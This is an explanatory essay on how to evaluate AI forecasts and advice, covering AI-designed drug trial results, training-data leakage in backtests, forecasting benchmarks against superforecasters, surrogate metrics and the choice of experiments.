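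Good phase 2 results for other lung-fibrosis drugs have been followed by both success and failure in phase 3. The trade magazine GEN reports that Boehringer Ingelheim took nerandomilast into phase 3 after it slowed the loss of lung function over 12 weeks, the same length as rentosertib's trial. In phase 3, patients on the higher dose lost about 115 milliliters of lung capacity over a year, compared with about 184 for those on the placebo, and the FDA approved the drug in October 2025. But it didn't significantly reduce a combined count of flare-ups, hospital stays for breathing problems and deaths. Roche's zinpentraxin alfa slowed the decline over 28 weeks in phase 2 but did no better than the placebo in phase 3.

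Promising early results have also failed to hold up for some AI drugs. Recursion's lead drug, REC-994, was meant to treat abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In brain scans after a year, the vessels seemed to be shrinking in patients on the highest dose, but the signs that the drug worked did not last, and Recursion dropped it in 2025. MedCity News lists an AI-discovered schizophrenia drug among the disappointments of 2023. Ulotaront's developers had found it with a machine-learning system that analyzed the behavior of mice, and it clearly beat a placebo in a phase 2 trial of 245 patients with schizophrenia. It then failed in two phase 3 trials, in which patients on the placebo also improved a lot.

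Phase 1 has its own failures. Schrödinger stopped developing the leukemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

### What a trial register leaves out

Outsiders know about most of these failures because companies have to disclose trials before they have the results. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) describes the US rule that researchers must register drug trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post the results within a year of finishing, whether they are good or bad. Anyone can therefore list the trials that started and check what happened to each, which largely solves the problem that makes Earth AI's 75% so hard to verify.

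The register is incomplete, partly because US law doesn't require sponsors to register phase 1 trials, where AI drugs look best, although leading medical journals won't publish a trial of any phase unless it was registered. Results are also often late or missing. DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials that were due to report, and had posted any results for 64%.

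The register also doesn't identify AI-designed drugs. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 8,532 AI-related trials there by searching for keywords, but those trials test AI in medicine, such as diagnostic software. To count AI-designed drugs, evaluators must decide which drugs qualify, often after the results are known. Suppose 40 of 100 AI-assisted drugs succeed, and people later remember AI's role in 90% of the successes but only 60% of the failures. The count would then include 36 successes and 36 failures, a success rate of 50% instead of 40%. Companies could prevent this by stating AI's role when they register the trial.

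Phase 1 success rates leave out candidates that never reach a trial. Insilico has nominated 31 drug candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for trials. Some of the other 18 may still be heading for trials, and the company may have sold or abandoned others. A company that drops more of its doubtful candidates before phase 1 will have a higher success rate in phase 1, even if its AI is no better than anyone else's. Dropping them early is good for the volunteers, but it makes the rate a poor way to compare AI systems.

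Companies could make the register much more useful by filing a probability of success with each trial, as Norwegian oil companies do with each well. Insilico already uses its own software, inClinico, to predict trial outcomes. Evaluators could check the forecasts phase by phase. The first results would come within a year or two, though for lung fibrosis they would still be about lung capacity, not survival.

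## Language models as advisers: test scores, live forecasts and later outcomes

Insilico's inClinico forecasts only clinical trials, but a general-purpose language model will give a probability for almost any event and advise people on what to do about it. Suppose a company asks one whether to build a copper smelter, and the model gives a 70% chance that the smelter will be profitable in 2033. The company has to decide this year, so it can judge the model only on other questions whose answers are already known or soon will be.

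### Questions about the past

The cheapest test is a backtest, in which the company gives the model a past date, say January 2023, asks it about events of the following year, and scores the answers the same day. But the model's training data may include text from after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how later knowledge gets into such tests through the training data, the search engine and the choice of questions.

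Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, and careful testers use only questions settled after that date. But these dates are approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. They can't rule out a lucky guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

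Many forecasting systems also search the web, and testers restrict the results to pages from before the test date, but search engines often get page dates wrong. One search limited to the first nine months of 2024 returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. The ranking can also leak information about later events, even when every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently shows the city's Institute of Virology, probably because today's search engine reflects what people have looked for since.

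The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already no. A model that can infer the date of the test can therefore infer the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another needed no forecasting for reasons like this.

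Questions that testers write from old news reports can give away their answers. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask unless someone had found one there. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset that included it. A backtest on past smelters would have a related problem, because projects that companies abandoned early leave few news reports to write questions from.

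### How much a small leak is worth

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way toward the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, so it multiplies the Brier score, which is the squared error, by (1 − w)². Suppose the forecast without the leak was 30% and the event happened, giving a Brier score of 0.49. A leak with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 65% and cuts the score to about 0.12. That is three quarters of the improvement that would come from knowing the answer, and a leak with w = 0.3 gives about half.

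The benefit is largest for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered well. These are also the cases a company most wants to test, such as an unexpected crash in the copper price.

Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can easily mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data couldn't have contained the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to a crowd of human forecasters. This is probably because a model's knowledge goes stale, so it legitimately does better on events soon after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't distinguish this effect from leakage using scores alone, however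 many questions they use.

Zhang and Stadie propose two other tests for leaked answers. The first checks for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, which suggests a leak because knowledge should go stale gradually. The second compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. Both tests detected leaks that the researchers had planted in test models. In five current models that the usual check would have flagged, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested, so it would be wrong to throw out every backtest.

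Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a cutoff date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge how old their own knowledge is. The paper instead breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one, and lets the forecast use only those from before the cutoff.

Leaks matter most when the difference between scores is small. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, slightly better than the 0.111 scored by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. A small leak could produce that 0.003 difference. The system's developers also tested it on 64 live questions, but said these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

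### Questions about the next few months

Live forecasting avoids leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. The best-known test is ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from data series, such as economic statistics, and half from prediction markets. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

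The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The institute extrapolates from them, and admits that doing so grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison measures AI systems against human forecasts from a single point in time. The objection is correct, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' services.

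On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, compared 527 entries with the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

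No market quotes the chance that a particular smelter will be profitable, so the company's question is more like the ones without a market price. The 51.5 probably understates how well the best systems would do on such questions, since the baseline models lacked the search tools and other aids those systems use. Still, it suggests that a good score on market questions is weak evidence of how well a model will answer questions that no crowd has already considered.

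The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer contest between people and bots. Both answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team and compared it with the ten professionals. The bot team scored 1.25 points per question lower than the professionals, with a 95% range from 4.87 lower to 2.37 higher. A year earlier, the bots had been 20 points behind.

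The professionals' lead was even smaller in the summer contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points (p = 0.935). That implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could be better at forecasting. The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A company that asks an ordinary chatbot about its smelter shouldn't assume the forecast is as good as a professional's.

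Luck also partly determines who tops any one season's ranking, because many questions depend on the same few events. Suppose 50 questions all depend on whether there is a recession, which has a 50% chance. Each event asked about has a 90% chance of happening in a recession and a 10% chance otherwise. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes a recession and answers 90% scores 0.09 if it comes and 0.73 if it doesn't. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler will still win easily half the time. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several periods, each with a different starting date.

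### From months to years

Even when one model is really better at forecasting a few months ahead, it may not be the better choice for longer horizons. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compared a model trained specifically to forecast stock prices with GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. The specialised model scored higher on short-horizon questions (56.4 to 48.9), but GLM-5.3 scored higher on long-horizon ones (57.4 to 52.3).

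*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found a broader reversal among 28 models. Models with higher general capability made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (rank correlation 0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). The 95% range for the second figure is −0.72 to −0.02, so the reversal could be much weaker than that estimate suggests. A plausible explanation is that the more capable models raised the top of their forecast ranges to follow a rising trend, and when the trend broke, the outcome fell far below that. The return on a copper smelter depends on trends in prices and demand, so this kind of error could be very expensive.

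In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Three years of results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for later decades.

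Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more but learned little from them, because many were too vague to score and the forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. A company using a language model can avoid both faults by requiring a probability and an exact criterion for every question. It could ask several hundred questions that resolve after three months, one year and three years, and see how quickly the model's advantage over the base rate shrinks. If the advantage is gone after a year, the company has no reason to trust the 70% for 2033. If it lasts three years, the company still has to extrapolate, but it has measured results to extrapolate from.

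### Contradictions

A company can find some errors in a language model's forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Suppose it asks the model in separate conversations for the chance that a smelter will be profitable in 2033 and the chance that it won't. The model gives 70% and 45%. These add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong.

Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%, which add up to 100%. This correction improves the model's score whatever happens:

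| Outcome in 2033 | Sum of squared errors, 70% and 45% | Sum of squared errors, 62.5% and 37.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | 0.2925 | 0.28125 |
| No profit | 0.7925 | 0.78125 |

The gain is 0.01125 in both rows, so the company already knows that the original pair was worse. Few other checks give such a definite result this early.

The corrected pair may still be badly wrong. Suppose the true chance of a profit is 30%. An adviser who knew that would answer 30% and 70%, and would beat the original pair by 0.2225 on average. Removing the contradiction gives only about 5% of that improvement. A model could also avoid contradicting itself by answering 50% to every such question and to its opposite, but its answers would be useless.

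Failing a consistency check is therefore a good reason to reject advice, but passing one is weak evidence that the advice is sound. Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that models weren't very consistent, so the checks were likely to find contradictions. The checks will become less informative if developers train models to pass them, because a model can learn to make its answers agree without learning anything about the subject of its advice.

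### When a test score can replace a trial

Software companies often face a faster version of the smelter problem. When a company changes the instructions for an AI support agent, it can quickly score the new version offline, often by having another language model grade sample replies. But to find out whether the change solves more customers' problems, it has to run an A/B test, in which a random half of customers get the new version. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when the offline score is enough.

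Schultzberg argues that a company should validate an offline score by checking whether past product changes that raised the score also improved the real outcome. Statisticians use the same trial-level check for surrogates in medicine, with data from drug trials. Developers usually check whether the AI grader agrees with human graders, which Schultzberg considers the wrong evidence.

In Schultzberg's invented example, a company has records of 200 past changes, and the effect on the offline score explains 60% of the variation in the real effect. Because both measurements are noisy, it would explain only 24% in the raw records, and the company has to subtract the noise to get the true figure. If a new change raises the offline score by 2.94 percentage points, its predicted real benefit is about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so there is a 10% chance that the change does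 nothing or does harm.

A company willing to accept that risk would release any change that scores above 2.94 points, drop any below −3.02, and run an A/B test on the rest. Even with an offline measure this good, about 80% of changes would still need the test.

An AI grader can also be biased against one version. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the grader recognizes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's. A real improvement of 2 points then shows up as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

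Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 A/B tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The effect on this rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule detected this mismatch and sent every headline to an A/B test. An informative headline isn't necessarily one that people click on, so the result doesn't show that offline scores are generally useless.

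Once a company releases changes on offline scores alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect customers, so the relationship between the scores and the effects on customers could weaken without anyone noticing. This is the selective labels problem again. Schultzberg proposes sending a random share of such changes to an A/B test anyway. The smelter company can't estimate the relationship in the first place, because it has no set of comparable past decisions with both the model's advice and the results.

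### Predicting the long run from the short run

Companies mostly care about what customers do over months or years, which a two-week A/B test can't measure directly. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed estimating these long-term effects with a surrogate index. Analysts take older records that include both early measurements and the final outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measurements. They then apply the model to everyone in the new experiment and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

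Suppose a bank tests whether a language model's advice helps small businesses survive for five years. In older records, 70% of businesses whose sales grew in the first three months survived, compared with 50% of the others. In the experiment, sales grew at 55% of the businesses that got the advice and 40% of those that didn't.

predicted survival with advice = 0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 50% = 61%

predicted survival without it = 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 50% = 58%

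According to the index, the advice raises survival by three percentage points. This is right only if sales growth meets Prentice's criterion for a surrogate. If the model raised sales by telling businesses to borrow heavily, and the debt cuts survival by five points whatever happens to sales, the advice lowers survival by two points overall.

Such errors can be hard to detect. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) tested the index on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, using early signals to predict purchases. The estimated effect was off by about 25% on average, and the 95% ranges contained the right answer only 7% of the time. A statistical check for this problem detected it in just 11% of trials. Chen recommends correcting the predictions with final outcomes already known for a random sample of customers, but a first smelter would have no final outcomes to use.

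People who run these experiments professionally are less worried about early results, within limits. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 A/B tests. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself.

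Short-term results don't always predict long-term ones. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for building or checking a surrogate. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, but the workshop participants found that few platforms have enough long ones to learn good surrogates from.

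A company that makes similar decisions repeatedly can combine early and late results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify recommends new podcasts. The goal is listening over 60 days, and the system updates its estimate for each show daily as data comes in. This did better than using only early signals or waiting for the full 60 days. A company that makes many smaller investments could similarly update its trust in an adviser as permits, construction costs and first sales come in.

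### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Advice about which experiment to run next is closer to what KoBold's drilling planner does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model chooses experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

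This skill would plausibly carry over to slower fields. The coding agent was held fixed, so the result reflects the choice of experiments more than skill at programming. The best of several experts is also a demanding standard. Picking a test that could change the conclusion is useful in any science, and it matters more when tests are slow. At Mingomba's pace of three months a hole with one rig, a model that needed ten holes where a geologist needed 23 would save more than three years.

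These results may not carry over to fields where outcomes take years. A computer can produce the results of AI experiments quickly, so a model can use them to correct a poor first choice. Developers can also train models on large numbers of such tasks, which is impossible with smelters or five-year drug trials. AI research is probably also far better documented in the training data than most mining districts, where companies keep their results private. And we can't tell from eight tasks in one field how performance varies between fields.

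For a single irreversible decision like the smelter, the case against seems stronger. A drilling program is a better candidate because it at least produces a series of results to learn from. A useful test would be to repeat the tasks but have the model and the experts choose all their experiments before seeing any results. If the model's lead mostly disappeared, that would mean the lead depends on fast feedback, which slow fields can't provide.

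### Advice that changes the outcome

Many outcomes, unlike the amount of copper in the ground, depend on how people respond to the forecast. Suppose the model puts the risk that power shortages will shut the smelter down at 60%, so the company builds its own generator and the smelter keeps running. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. A forecast of 5% would have received a better score, 0.0025, even though following it might have led to a shutdown.

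The reverse can happen too. If every bank asks the same model about the smelter and it gives a low chance of success, they may all refuse to lend. The project then fails for lack of money, which makes the forecast look accurate.

The company can reduce the problem by asking for two forecasts, one for each choice. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of a shutdown without the generator and 10% with it. If the company builds the generator, it should score only the 10% forecast. It can't observe what would have happened at this smelter without the generator, so checking the 60% forecast requires similar plants that had no generator, ideally for reasons unrelated to their shutdown risk.

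Language models may be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell the company what it needs to know, which is what building a smelter would cause in today's market. Companies tend to build smelters when copper is booming, so the smelters they build may often be profitable partly because of the boom.

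The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it out many times to see how each choice turns out. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world. That is only a guess, since the copper market lacks the game's fixed rules.

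### Replacement before the results arrive

By 2033 the company will almost certainly be using a different model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a version of Grok run a year later. A forecaster's record normally becomes more useful as it grows, but by the time a language model has a long record, people have usually stopped using that model.

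Live contests take too long to confirm small differences between bots. The spread of scores in Metaculus's spring contest implies that confirming a gap of 1.25 points would require about 1,650 shared questions, or roughly 17 contests of that size. At three contests a year, that would take more than five years, and developers would have replaced every bot in the comparison several times by then.

A newer version of a model doesn't always score higher. Metaculus gave dozens of models the same prompt in spring 2026, and GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 while the later GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. The ranges overlap, so the difference may be luck, but a company can't assume that a new model will forecast as well as the old one. Comparing published scores from different dates is also risky. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the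 benchmark's scale had changed, although their forecasts hadn't.

The company should therefore run the old and new models side by side on the same live questions for a few months before switching. It should also keep every forecast with its date, the model's version, the exact question and any market price the model saw. When the outcomes arrive, they will show whether the company's way of using advice works, even if the model that gave the advice is no longer in use.

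The saved forecasts can be useful before 2033. Each year the company could ask the latest model its open questions. By Peel and Brooks's rule for prospects, new information shouldn't raise or lower sound forecasts on average. If new models keep cutting the old 70% forecasts to 50%, the old ones were probably too optimistic, and the company may learn this in time to cancel the smelter's second phase. The warning would be weaker if all the questions depended on the copper price, since one fall could lower every forecast at once.
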